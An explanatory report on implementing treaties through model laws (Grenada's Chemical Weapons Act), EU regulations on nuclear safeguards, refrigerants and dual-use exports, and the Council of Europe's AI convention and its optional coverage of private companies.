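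In *Use of the Web Edition of the Manual for National Implementation*, Tanzman and Kellman (2000) present a prototype chemical weapons act from Argonne National Laboratory and DePaul University in the United States. They assembled it from the laws and draft laws of 18 countries. The main offences come from Malta, the inspectors' powers from Denmark and the rule on warrants from Canada. Under the prototype, the national authority can be either a lead ministry, as in Finland, or a council of ministries, as in Peru.

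A country that uses a checklist writes its own text. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation* lists what a law must prohibit, define and require, with the treaty article beside each item. Officials in any legal system can compare the list with their existing laws, but two countries can tick the same item with very different laws.

Model laws often mix treaty duties with their drafters' own ideas. The OPCW's sample clauses, for example, require companies to protect Schedule 1 chemicals from unauthorised people, a duty the convention does not explicitly mention. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) avoids this by putting obligations and best practices in separate columns. It lists annual declarations as an obligation and checking a plant's figures against other sources as a best practice.

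A legislative guide explains the choices behind a law. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Handbook on Nuclear Law* (2003) discusses principles, such as a regulator independent of the industry, then covers subjects including reactors, transport, liability and export controls. A second volume added sample provisions in 2010. The 1540 Committee's voluntary guide on export controls came 21 years after Resolution 1540. According to UNODA, the Committee developed it under a 2022 Security Council resolution.

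Drafters can also consult the OPCW's online compendium of laws from 57 countries that reported complete legislation. Ireland's entry is a single act, while France's consists of its defence code and 14 decrees and orders. The compendium is partly out of date. It includes a Slovenian act that has since been repealed and an Andorran law that the OPCW now counts as incomplete.

The most tailored help is a review of a country's own existing or draft laws. CBRNE Central, a trade news site, describes an online meeting in which OPCW experts reviewed Mauritania's laws with its officials. VERTIC drafts legislation free of charge, remotely or in the country's capital. VERTIC's *Legislative assistance to implement the CWC* gives governments the options of amending existing laws, passing a separate chemical weapons act or passing one act for several weapons treaties.

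### From a checklist to Grenada's statute

Grenada took part in an OPCW programme for legal drafters and passed its *Chemical Weapons Act, 2013* in November of that year. The table compares the Act with the checklist and with the sample clauses in the OPCW's *Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010).

| Subject | Checklist | OPCW's sample clauses | Grenada's act |
|---|---|---|---|
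| Making a chemical weapon | The law must prohibit it | An offence, with blanks for intent, prison term and fine | An offence with a penalty of up to life in prison |
| Admitting OPCW inspectors | The law must provide for access | The owner must grant access, and a court can issue a warrant | The minister may make regulations |
| Helping the inspectors | The law must oblige operators and staff to do so | A duty to cooperate, and an offence of obstruction | No specific duty or offence |
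| Running a Schedule 3 plant | The owner must file declarations | The owner must file declarations | The owner must file declarations and get an authorisation |

Grenada's offence of making a chemical weapon differs little from the sample clause. Grenada set the penalty but did not specify whether the offender must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, a choice the sample clause leaves open, so a court would have to decide. The United Nations matrix for Grenada under Resolution 1540 marks this ban with an X and cites the section.

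Under the OPCW's sample clauses, the owner of a plant must let inspectors in, show them records and let them take samples. The national authority assumes that the owner consents unless the owner objects by a deadline. If the owner objects, the authority applies for a search warrant, and the court must grant it if the inspection meets the conditions in the Chemical Weapons Convention. An appeal does not delay the inspection. Obstructing an inspection is an offence, but withholding consent is not an offence until a court has issued a warrant.

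Grenada's act requires the national authority to ensure that inspections take place and to accompany the OPCW's inspectors, but it does not require owners to admit them. A magistrate may issue a warrant to a national inspector who has reasonable grounds to expect evidence or an offence on the premises. A routine OPCW inspection involves no such suspicion, and the warrant would not cover the OPCW's inspectors.

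The government would have two weak arguments against an owner who refused entry. The act gives the convention the force of law, and it gives the authority all the powers it needs for its work. But the convention addresses states, and a court may want clearer words before it lets foreign inspectors into private premises. Regulations could supply the missing procedure. The gap matters little while Grenada has no plant for the OPCW to visit. The OPCW's *Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), a shorter set of clauses for countries without declarable plants, also leaves inspections to regulations, but it keeps the offence of obstruction.

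Under Saint Lucia's revised laws (Saint Lucia, 2023), an OPCW inspector may enter a facility for a routine or challenge inspection if the occupier consents or a warrant authorises it.

Grenada's drafters probably used several texts. Their section on confidential information follows Canada's almost word for word, but the prototype reproduces Canada's section too, so they could have copied it from either. Members of the 1540 Committee had also visited the island in April 2013, according to the United Nations.

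Some of the differences look like mistakes. The OPCW's checklist requires states to ban exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to countries outside the convention unless the receiving government has certified their end use. Grenada's act lists a licence, correct packaging and an end-user certificate, but joins them with "or", so read literally it lets a trader export the chemical with only the right packaging and label. The act's definitions also cite the wrong sections for the national authority and its inspectors. These errors will probably do little harm in Grenada, since only four countries remain outside the convention, but the OPCW's compendium includes the act, so drafters elsewhere may copy them.

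### Evidence on adoption and quality

Between 2012 and March 2019, 45 countries joined the OPCW's drafting programme. The OPCW (2019) named six of them (13%) that had passed a law: Cape Verde, Grenada, Laos, Panama, Paraguay and Uganda. Some of the others had attended only recently. At the March 2019 session, officials from the Marshall Islands and the Maldives each produced a draft bill and a timetable within a week, but more than six years later the Marshall Islands still had no reported law.

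These numbers do not show whether the programme helped, because the OPCW gives no figure for similar countries that stayed away. A government that sends officials to The Hague for a week probably wants a law already, which makes the programme look more effective than it is. But participating countries have also been slow to legislate, which makes it look less effective. A better test would compare countries that applied at the same time but received help in different years, since all of them were willing.

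Evaluators often rely on documents and interviews instead. Since 2011, New Zealand's government has paid its parliamentary drafting office to help Pacific countries, mainly the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau. The *Parliamentary Counsel Office legislative drafting assistance to Pacific nations evaluation report* used this method to assess that help. Interviews can show whether officials found the help useful and where a bill stalled, but they are much weaker evidence of what the country would have done without it.

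Even counting the states that have adopted a model law is difficult. UNCITRAL, the UN commission that writes model laws for international trade, lists 40 states with legislation "based on or influenced by" one of its texts. That list can include both a country that copied the whole model and one that borrowed a few ideas.

The most rigorous study of a model law's effects, *Unbundling the State* (Allen 2023), found harm from UNCITRAL's model law on commercial arbitration. That law lets companies take contract disputes to private arbitrators and obliges courts to enforce the results with few exceptions. The study compared how legal institutions changed in countries that enacted it and in countries that did not. After enactment, courts gradually became weaker, less predictable and less independent relative to courts in other countries, mostly where legal institutions had been weak to begin with.

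A country might enact such a law because its courts are already getting worse, and a simple comparison would then make the law look responsible for the decline. Allen therefore also looked at whether a country's export competitors had enacted the model law, which puts pressure on the country to follow whatever the condition of its own courts. The results were similar. Records from the International Chamber of Commerce showed that domestic companies used international arbitration more after such reforms. Allen's explanation is that companies with a private alternative stop pressing the government to improve the courts.

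This is good evidence that a country can adopt a model law and that companies will use it, but also that the law can have a harmful side effect. An arbitration law that the country drafted itself, with the same content, would probably have had the same effect, so this is not evidence against model laws as a drafting method. A chemical weapons act also works differently, because it does not let companies bypass the state, and it relies on judges to issue warrants and officials to check declarations. Allen expects international arrangements to strengthen the domestic institutions they depend on, but did not test this.

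### Capacity, legal fit and donors' interests

Critics object that countries copy laws they cannot apply. Grenada's act requires the national authority to set standards for building and running chemical plants. The authority's five members represent the customs, health, agriculture, fire and legal departments, and the act does not require any of them to know how a chemical plant works.

Tanzman and Kellman argue that a country without a chemical industry should legislate as if it might get one, because clear rules reduce the risk for companies that want to build there. That is reasonable for a short law, but companies also choose sites for their ports, power and markets, so an elaborate act is unlikely to attract a factory by itself. The OPCW's shorter kit suits small countries better. In its 2019 framework, the OPCW also asks officials to assess their needs first and then name an agency,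 a budget and a deadline for each task. Such a plan can show that nobody has the staff to carry out a duty, ideally before parliament votes on it.

Model laws can also fit poorly with local law, as the prototype does in places. Its Canadian section on warrants has a judge authorise entry when an owner refuses. A later section, from Italy, has the district attorney order the inspection to go ahead by force if someone obstructs it. A country that copied both would have two officials with overlapping powers, and in many common-law countries a prosecutor has no power to give such an order. Tanzman and Kellman anticipated this and told governments to check the prototype against their own constitution, laws and policies.

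The OPCW states in its kits that the clauses are "not meant as model provisions" for national drafts. The warning is sensible but easy to miss, since the OPCW also offers governments "Model Implementing Legislation" on its *National Implementation* web page. A ministry with one overworked drafter is the most likely to copy a text unchanged. Such a ministry needs someone who knows the local courts, which is an argument for sending a drafter to the capital.

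Drafting help can also favour whoever pays for it. The World Bank has helped poorer countries write laws that protect foreign investors. Most such laws give those investors rights without securing protection abroad for the country's own companies. There is little evidence for supporters' claim that these laws attract investment.

The suspicion is weaker where a treaty already fixes the content. Grenada had to ban chemical weapons whoever drafted its act, and an adviser could influence only details such as the penalty and the warrant procedure. Advisers have more room with export controls, because Resolution 1540 does not specify which goods to list. Countries that export advanced technology pay for much of the training and have an interest in other countries copying their lists. Non-Western governments also provide help. In February 2026, India and UNODA trained more than 20 officials from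 nine Asian and African countries in export controls.

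## EU regulations that implement treaties in all member states at once

An EU regulation binds companies directly in all 27 member states without each national parliament having to enact it. This makes it stronger than a model law, which a parliament can change, delay or ignore. The EU has used regulations to carry out treaties on nuclear material, refrigerants and modified organisms, and to apply the supplier groups' control lists. Its AI Act is also a regulation.

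### Regulations and directives

Suppose the EU accepts the invented treaty on substance X and adopts a regulation with the sentence "No person shall export X without a licence." From the day it applies, traders in Lisbon and Helsinki have the same duty. A court in either city must apply the regulation and set aside any conflicting national rule. Dualist members such as Ireland, where a treaty needs a national act to take effect in domestic law, passed one act when they joined that gives force to EU law in general.

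Unlike a regulation, a directive sets a result and a deadline, and each state passes its own law to reach that result. If Portugal missed the deadline for a directive restricting exports, a trader in Lisbon could go on exporting, because a government cannot enforce a directive against a private company until it has turned the directive into national law.

Nuclear safety and waste rules show the difference in practice. Member states had until August 2017 to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of their laws under an amended nuclear safety directive. The Commission then took formal steps against a number of them, according to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. In June 2018 the Commission also sent formal notices to Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Ireland, Latvia and Malta for failing to correctly transpose parts of a seven-year-old directive on radioactive waste (European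 Commission, 2018).

A regulation still leaves a lot to national law. It usually tells states to set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and lets them choose the amounts. National prosecutors bring the cases, national customs officers check the goods, and national authorities often issue the licences. If Portugal had set no penalty for a banned export, a Lisbon trader who made one would be breaking EU law, but a Portuguese court could not fine them.

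Under the EU's 2003 regulation on exports of genetically modified organisms, a Spanish company that wants to sell modified seed in Kenya must notify the Kenyan authority and wait for its written consent, as the Cartagena Protocol requires. Spain did not have to pass a law to create that duty, but it sets the penalties for companies that ship without consent. Some other parties to the protocol have not imposed the duty on their exporters.

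How much the EU does centrally varies between regimes:

| Task | Nuclear material | Refrigerants | Dual-use exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules for companies | EU level | EU level | EU level, with national additions |
| Decisions on individual companies | Commission | Commission, through quotas | National authorities |
| Inspections and border checks | Commission inspectors, alongside international ones | National | National |
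| Penalties | Commission, with help from states | National, within EU limits | National |

### Euratom inspectors in nuclear plants

Euratom is legally separate from the EU but has the same members and institutions. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its declared use. The Commission deals directly with the operators of nuclear plants rather than through a national authority.

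The detailed duties are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which replaced a regulation of 2005 on 6 July 2025. For a new fuel factory, they work roughly as follows:

1. The company sends the Commission a preliminary description as soon as it has settled the main design options, so that inspectors can ask for changes while these are still cheap. A complete description is due at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives.
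2. After consulting the company and the government, the Commission issues a decision addressed to that company. The decision sets out where the factory must measure its material, what records it must keep and what surveillance it must accept.
3. Within 15 days of the end of each month, the company reports every change in its stock.
4. About once a year, the company counts everything it holds and sends the Commission the results within 30 days.

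Suppose the last count found 10,000 kilograms of uranium, and the factory has since received 2,000 and shipped 1,500. Its books should show 10,500. If the new count finds 10,490, the other ten kilograms are "material unaccounted for". A small difference may be a measurement error, so inspectors check the records and measure some of the material themselves. According to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* (2018), the Commission's computers also compare each shipment one plant declares with the receipt another plant declares. Two companies, often in different countries, would therefore have to file matching false reports to hide a shipment within the EU.

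The Euratom treaty gives its inspectors a much stronger right of entry than OPCW inspectors have in the United States. They have access "at all times" to all places, data and people they need for their work. Government officials may go with them but may not delay them. If a company refuses entry, the Commission applies to the president of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. In an urgent case, the Commission can order the inspection itself and ask for the court's approval afterwards. The national government then has to get the inspectors in.

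The system also carries out the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which member states without nuclear weapons promised to accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Those states and Euratom have had a joint agreement with the agency since 1977. The agreement, reproduced in the Latvian legal database Likumi.lv, lists the Community's own inspections and sanctions among its safeguards. The Commission may pass operators' data on to the IAEA, and inspectors from the two bodies sometimes visit a plant together. The IAEA therefore receives figures compiled by a body that has inspected the plants, rather than by governments with nuclear industries to protect. The IAEA still does its own inspections, which is sensible because the Commission answers to the same governments.

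France, the one member with nuclear weapons, is exempt for materials and installations that it has assigned to defence.

### A pallet of uranium in Lingen

In May 1990 workers at a fuel factory in Lingen, Germany, left a pallet outside, next to the store for empty containers. The pallet held three boxes with about 147 kilograms of enriched uranium. Three days later another employee saw the radioactivity labels, assumed the containers were empty and replaced the labels. The pallet went by lorry to Luxembourg with 72 empty containers and then by cargo plane to Seattle. A sister company in Washington state found the uranium in a routine radiation check.

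The factory, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, reported the mistake to the Commission within a day of learning about it. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) accepted that nobody had acted on purpose and that no material was missing. It still found that the company had failed to announce an export and to record a change in its stock, and it placed the company under administration for four months. The administrator, whom the Commission and the German government were to choose together, could instruct managers and staff, but only on safeguards.

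The general rule did not require advance notice of such a small export. Its threshold is one "effective kilogram", calculated for enriched uranium by multiplying its weight by the square of its enrichment. The uranium in the three boxes, enriched to between 2.7 and 3.95%, was only about 0.2 effective kilograms. But the Commission's 1985 decision on this factory required notice of smaller exports too. A statute written for all plants could hardly have included such a rule, and few implementing laws let an authority set duties for individual plants.

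The company asked the European Court of Justice to annul the sanction. Under the Euratom treaty, such an appeal suspends the sanction unless the court orders otherwise, which gives companies some protection against a regulator that investigates, decides and punishes. The Commission can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, impose an administrator or take away the nuclear material, but the treaty does not let it impose a fine, which is odd by modern standards. The Commission used its power to impose sanctions again in *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (2021), which found that a Portuguese research centre had breached its duty to describe its installations.

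Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, compares these powers to the Commission's powers over cartels and says they explain why the Commission has detected no major diversion since 1958. Kilb worked for Euratom, and the record could mean either that the powers deterred diversion or that nobody wanted to divert material, since most member states had little reason to try. The record is better evidence that companies and governments will tolerate decades of intrusive inspection by an outside body.

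Central rules can also go out of date. A 2022 evaluation found that the 2005 regulation had gradually become less effective as technology changed. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023) followed in December 2023, and the new regulation took another 18 months. Companies do not have to use its new forms for monthly stock reports until October 2028.

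### Refrigerant quotas from Brussels

The EU and its member states are all parties to the Montreal Protocol, which allows them to meet their consumption limits jointly. The EU can therefore have one cap for its whole market, and a gas shipment that arrives in Rotterdam counts toward that cap rather than a Dutch limit.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/590 on substances that deplete the ozone layer* (2024) covers what remains of the older gases. According to the European Commission's guidance page *ODS legislation*, the EU had largely stopped making and using them by 2010, except for a few uses such as chemical production. The EU meets the licensing duty in Article 4B by requiring companies to apply to the Commission for import and export licences.

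HFCs are a much bigger business. Under a second 2024 regulation, on fluorinated gases, the Commission gives each producer and importer a yearly quota, measured by the warming effect of the gas. A company with a quota of 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent can sell about 70 tonnes of HFC-134a or 148 tonnes of HFC-32, which causes less than half as much warming per tonne. The total for all companies is about 43 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2026 and falls to zero in 2050, whereas the Kigali Amendment does not require a full phase-out. Quotas used to be free, but companies now pay three euros per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which recovers a small part of the benefit to established firms.

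The Commission can set a company's HFC quota to the tonne, but it has no officers at the border. When quotas tightened after 2017, HFC prices in the EU rose far above those in neighbouring countries, which made smuggling profitable. A driver who smuggles cylinders from Turkey into Bulgaria can usually take them on to Germany without another customs check, so weak checks at one point on the single market's external border undermine enforcement in all 27 states.

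In 2022 industry estimated that illegal trade made up as much as 30% of the EU market. This is an upper limit, and it comes from companies that lose sales to smugglers and want stricter enforcement. A 2019 survey in the German state of Hesse found that about 25% of one gas was illegal. That share is high for a place with a capable administration, far from the likely points of entry. But the survey covered only one gas in one state, so it cannot confirm the industry's figure for the EU.

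The EU's 2014 regulation, since replaced, was part of the problem because it targeted the company that first put a gas on the EU market. An inspector who found suspicious cylinders at a wholesaler had to show how they had entered the EU, and the wholesaler could claim not to know. Germany closed this gap for itself in 2021. Its chemicals law now bans the resale of illegally imported HFCs and requires sellers to pass on a declaration that traces the gas to a lawful source. A smuggler could avoid the German rule by selling in another member state.

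The 2024 regulation makes national enforcement more uniform. It requires the Commission to connect its quota database to customs systems, so that customs officers can see whether an importer has any quota left. States still set the fines for illegal trade, but the maximum fine must be at least five times the market value of the gas, or eight times for a repeat offence within five years. A judge or agency can still impose much less than the maximum. National officials also still need their own instructions. In Greece, the tax and customs authority (AADE) issued a circular on the parallel ozone regulation in July 2024, five months after the regulation was published, according to AADE's *Ozone Depleting Substances (ODS)*.

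### One dual-use list and 27 licensing states

Under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, all member states apply the same control list. Most of the list comes from the supplier groups, and the European Commission can update it without a new law. It did so seven times between September 2021 and December 2025. Each update takes effect in every member state on the same day, without the delays that followed the listing of the Novichok agents. The list applies even in Cyprus, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

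National authorities decide who gets a licence. In 2024 they authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion, or 3% of the EU's exports of goods, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). They refused 487 transactions, worth about €200 million according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

The regulation itself grants general authorisations for lower-risk exports, which any company that meets the conditions can use. These made up 89,388 of the 133,470 authorisations and notifications that year, but only about 12% of the value. Individual licences and "global" ones, which allow one exporter to make many shipments, accounted for €60.5 billion, according to the European Commission. National officials therefore decided on at least 78% of the trade by value.

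National authorities can reach different decisions on similar cases. To limit this, the regulation requires them to share their refusals. If Belgium has refused to let a company send a machine to a certain buyer, Italy must consult Belgium before it licenses an essentially identical sale, but it can still approve the sale. A licence from any member state is valid throughout the EU, so customs officers in Antwerp have to accept an Italian one.

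Member states may also add their own controls, for instance on unlisted goods, brokers or transit. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) gathers these national measures in one place because the regulation does not list them. In September 2023, the Netherlands began to require licences for some advanced chip-making machines that were not on the EU list. The Dutch rule did not automatically apply to manufacturers in other member states. This freedom lets a government act before all 27 agree, and it also means that the single EU list is only a minimum.

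Penalties also differ between member states, and the EU has only partly aligned them. A 2024 directive on sanctions requires a maximum prison term of at least five years for serious violations, including trade in dual-use goods with a sanctioned country. It does not cover an unlicensed sale to a country that is not under sanctions. The EU thus had to use a directive, implemented through 27 national laws, to make the penalties for breaking its regulations more alike.

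### Could other groups of states copy it?

The Court of Justice probably matters most. It can order a company to admit inspectors, annul a sanction against that company and fine a government that does not carry out EU law. National courts refer questions of interpretation to it, so a word in a regulation should mean the same in every member state. OPCW members have no such court, and each can interpret its treaty duties in its own way.

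The EU's common budget pays for inspectors and databases that a small state could not afford. Malta does not have to design its own nuclear accounting system, and a ministry with one drafter does not have to write a quota system. The single market gives companies a reason to comply, since a firm without a quota loses access to all 27 member states. But smuggled gas also spreads through the single market, so this advantage depends on customs work that the EU does not control.

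All three regulations depend on an earlier decision by the member states to let common institutions make binding law, often by majority vote, so a government can be outvoted and its companies still bound. Unlike the states that Resolution 1540 bound, EU members consented to this kind of legislation, in treaties they negotiated over decades for reasons that had little to do with arms or refrigerants. Even so, they have kept chemical weapons inspections under national laws.

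Other states have copied parts of the model. Seventeen mostly French-speaking African countries belong to OHADA, an organisation that writes common business law. Its "uniform acts" apply directly in every member state, and a common court in Abidjan makes the final rulings on them. OHADA leaves criminal penalties to its members, so penalties took effect in some states years before others. Senegal set its penalties in 1998 and Cameroon in 2003, while several others took much longer. OHADA could in principle adopt a uniform act on refrigerant licences, for example, but it would need a wider mandate and money for enforcement.

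Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in the single market and accept many EU regulations, but their agreement with the EU requires them to make each one part of their national law. The EU text therefore works more like a compulsory model law for them.

Brazil and Argentina, by contrast, set up a joint agency, ABACC, in 1991 without a common legislature or a supranational court. Its inspectors from each country check the other's nuclear plants, alongside the IAEA. Operators report to their national authority, so both countries still need their own laws, but neither has to rely on the other's word. Two rivals with a few plants each could arrange this more easily than a large group could.

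When Britain left Euratom, Parliament had to pass a new act, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation took over accounting for nuclear material. The regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections at four British facilities in its 2024 report. A country with an experienced regulator can therefore do this work alone. The countries that would gain most from a common regulation have weak ministries and few legal drafters, and most belong to regional groups whose decisions still need a national law.

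## The Council of Europe's AI convention and private companies

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The organisation cannot make laws that bind companies directly. The convention requires governments to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but each government decides how far to apply the treaty's duties to private companies.

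### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention had 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database. They included the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU, which signed for its 27 members. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories had ratified the day after the Dutch count, it could not take effect before 1 February 2027, so in December 2026 it is not in force for anyone, including the EU.

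### What governments have to do

Many of the duties in the treaty text, which the Council of Europe (2024) published, require each party to "adopt or maintain measures". The measures must, among other things:

- make AI systems transparent enough for their context and risks, including by identifying AI-generated content;
- give people enough information to contest a decision that relied on AI, and somewhere to complain;
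- identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with tests before first use where appropriate.

Governments must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that they find incompatible with human rights.

"Maintain" means that a state can rely on laws it already has. Under the official explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), non-binding guidance and industry agreements can also count as measures. Courts may consult the report because the negotiators prepared it together with the treaty, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.

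No article of the convention requires a licence, a register of companies or a penalty, so it is weaker on punishment than even the Cartagena Protocol. The digital rights network EDRi complained in *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024) that the convention's imprecise wording makes the duties hard to enforce.

### The two options in Article 3

Article 3 divides AI activities by who carries them out. Under paragraph 1(a), each party must apply the whole convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. If a city hires a company to screen benefit claims with AI, the convention covers that work.

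Paragraph 1(b) covers all other private actors, such as a bank that uses AI to assess loans. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from these actors' activities and must declare, when it signs or ratifies, how it will do so. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".

A party must address the risks under either option. But according to the explanatory report, it does not necessarily need new legislation and may use "administrative and voluntary measures". A government could therefore choose the second option, negotiate a code of conduct with its technology companies and argue that it had complied.

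Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds the two options hard to distinguish. The duties that the first option extends to companies are mostly duties on the government to have "measures", which can also be non-binding, so this option is less strict than it sounds. It still gives other governments a list of subjects to ask about, such as complaints and testing.

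A party can change its declaration at any time. The drafters expected governments that chose the second option to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolved, but a party can also move from the first option to the second.

Federal states may also reserve the right to accept only duties that fit their division of powers. On matters that belong to provinces or states, the federal government then only has to inform them of the treaty's provisions, with a favourable opinion, and encourage them to act. Canada could use this clause to avoid the problem it had with the labour conventions of the 1930s.

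### Security, defence and research

A party does not have to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security, whoever carries them out. A company that builds a surveillance system for an intelligence agency could fall outside the convention, although the government would still have to respect human rights law. If the company also sold the system to shopping centres, the convention would cover that use. National defence is outside the convention altogether.

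The third exclusion covers research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This could exclude much of a frontier AI developer's work before it releases a model. The convention does not define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether a model used only by the developer's own staff counts. Governments must still exchange relevant information about risks that arise in research, but the convention does not specifically require developers to report those risks to governments.

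### How companies became optional

The first drafts of the convention, from 2022 and early 2023, applied to public and private actors. They also gave people specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. According to Stoyanova, the negotiators removed both provisions in the draft of July 2023.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the dispute from interviews with participants. The United States took part as an observer and insisted it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working for them. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded, applied mostly to federal agencies. American officials therefore wanted an "opt-in", under which the treaty would cover other companies only if a government chose to include them.

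Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. In January 2024 these countries and Israel threatened not to sign a treaty that covered private companies, according to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), by the law firm Akin Gump.

The European Commission wanted an "opt-out", which would have covered companies by default but let governments exempt them. It could compromise because the AI Act was going to bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty required. Many EU governments, including those of Germany and France, also cared more about attracting signatories than about strict rules. The Commission eventually secured a requirement that parties to the treaty make a declaration.

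Hoxtell calls the result a victory for the opt-in. That is mostly right, but even a government that chooses "other appropriate measures" has promised to address risks from companies. The wording also meant that the United States did not have to openly exempt its companies from a human rights treaty.

The two sides swapped positions on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU member states had just excluded national security from the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty.

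Companies had little reason to lobby hard. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part, but private-sector attendance dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft. American companies did not expect the treaty to lead to new rules for them.

The Council of Europe keeps governments' negotiating positions confidential, and its secretariat told Stoyanova in 2025 that the preparatory documents were not public. Accounts of who wanted what therefore depend on interviews and leaks, and warrant some caution.

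### Objections from data-protection officials and campaigners

The EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), which had worked on the treaty as part of the EU delegation, warned before the last round of talks in March 2024 that the draft "could prove to be a missed opportunity" (EDPS, 2024). The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, unanimously called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the convention to them in full. After the Council of Europe adopted the text in May, the Forum on Information and Democracy made the same appeal to signatories in *The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024).

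Campaigners argued that most of the risks to human rights come from AI that private companies design and use. The negotiators excluded the campaigners from the drafting group, but the campaigners still won some changes, including the requirement in Article 16 to assess risks to human rights.

The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel all signed the convention, but two years later none of them had ratified it. The only signatory that had was the EU, which had wanted stricter rules for companies. Defenders of the compromise could argue that a stricter treaty without the United States would have had little effect on the largest AI companies, but the record so far only weakly supports this.

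### What the signatories have declared

By October 2026 the Dutch database contained three declarations on private companies.

| Signatory | Ratified | Approach to private companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU | May 2026 | Will apply the convention's duties through the AI Act |
| Norway | No | Will apply the convention's duties |
| Ukraine | No | Will take "other appropriate measures", without naming any |
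| Switzerland | No | No declaration yet; plans a law and voluntary measures |
| UK, US, Canada, Japan | No | No declaration yet |

The European Parliament approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Because the AI Act is a regulation, the EU did not need 27 national laws to carry out its declaration. The declaration covers companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU, and says other EU laws may also apply. It does not mention companies that develop AI in Europe only for export.

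The treaty adds little to the duties of companies in the EU. If the EU later weakened the AI Act, other parties could object that the EU no longer met its treaty duties, but those duties are so general that a breach would often be hard to prove.

Norway's one-sentence declaration does not bind Norwegian companies by itself, so the government will have to rely on existing laws or pass new ones. Because Norway takes part in the EU's single market, it could also use the AI Act once that act is part of Norwegian law.

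Switzerland decided in February 2025 to ratify the convention and is preparing a law before it does so. The draft will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, and the government plans to consult the public on it in spring 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial intelligence*. Fintech News Switzerland reported that the framework will apply mainly to public bodies. The measures officials and advisers have discussed for companies include codes of ethics, standards and voluntary commitments by individual industries, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026).

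### One company in Oslo and Kyiv

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and supermarket chains in Oslo and Kyiv use it. Norway and Ukraine have both ratified the convention and kept their declarations.

Norway has to apply the convention's duties to the company and its customers. It needs measures to ensure that somebody documents how the software works and assesses whether it discriminates, for example against women. A rejected applicant should be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to challenge the decision. If Norway does this by statute, the company has to keep the records and could face a penalty for failing to do so.

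Ukraine has to address the same risk of discrimination but can choose its own method. A ministry might publish guidance and invite recruitment companies to sign a code of conduct. A company could refuse to sign without breaking any law, but would still have to obey Ukraine's existing rules on discrimination and personal data.

If Kyiv's public employment service then hires the company to rank applicants, Ukraine must apply the full convention to that work. The company could therefore have more duties to people who apply through the public service than to those who apply directly to the supermarket, even if the software is identical.

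### What the Conference of the Parties can check

Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The report describes what the government has done about AI in public bodies and in private companies. Since the convention cannot take effect before February 2027, the first reports may not be due until 2029.

The conference consists of representatives of the governments that submit the reports. It can discuss problems, hold public hearings, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help parties settle disputes. It can also compare a government's report with its declaration. If Ukraine reported only a code of conduct that no company had signed, other parties could ask how this addressed the risks. But the conference's recommendations are not binding, and the convention gives it no power to inspect companies, demand their documents,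 hear complaints from individuals or penalise governments.

How useful the reports are will depend largely on their format, which the conference has yet to choose. The format could require governments to name their laws and the authority in charge, and to state how many complaints that authority received. If governments have to say only whether measures exist, readers will learn as little from the reports as they did from the early counts of ozone licensing systems.

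The convention leaves the supervision of companies to national bodies. Each party must have at least one independent oversight body with enough powers, expertise and resources. The explanatory report allows this body to be part of a government department if it is separate enough from those it oversees. The body can examine a company's records only if national law allows it.

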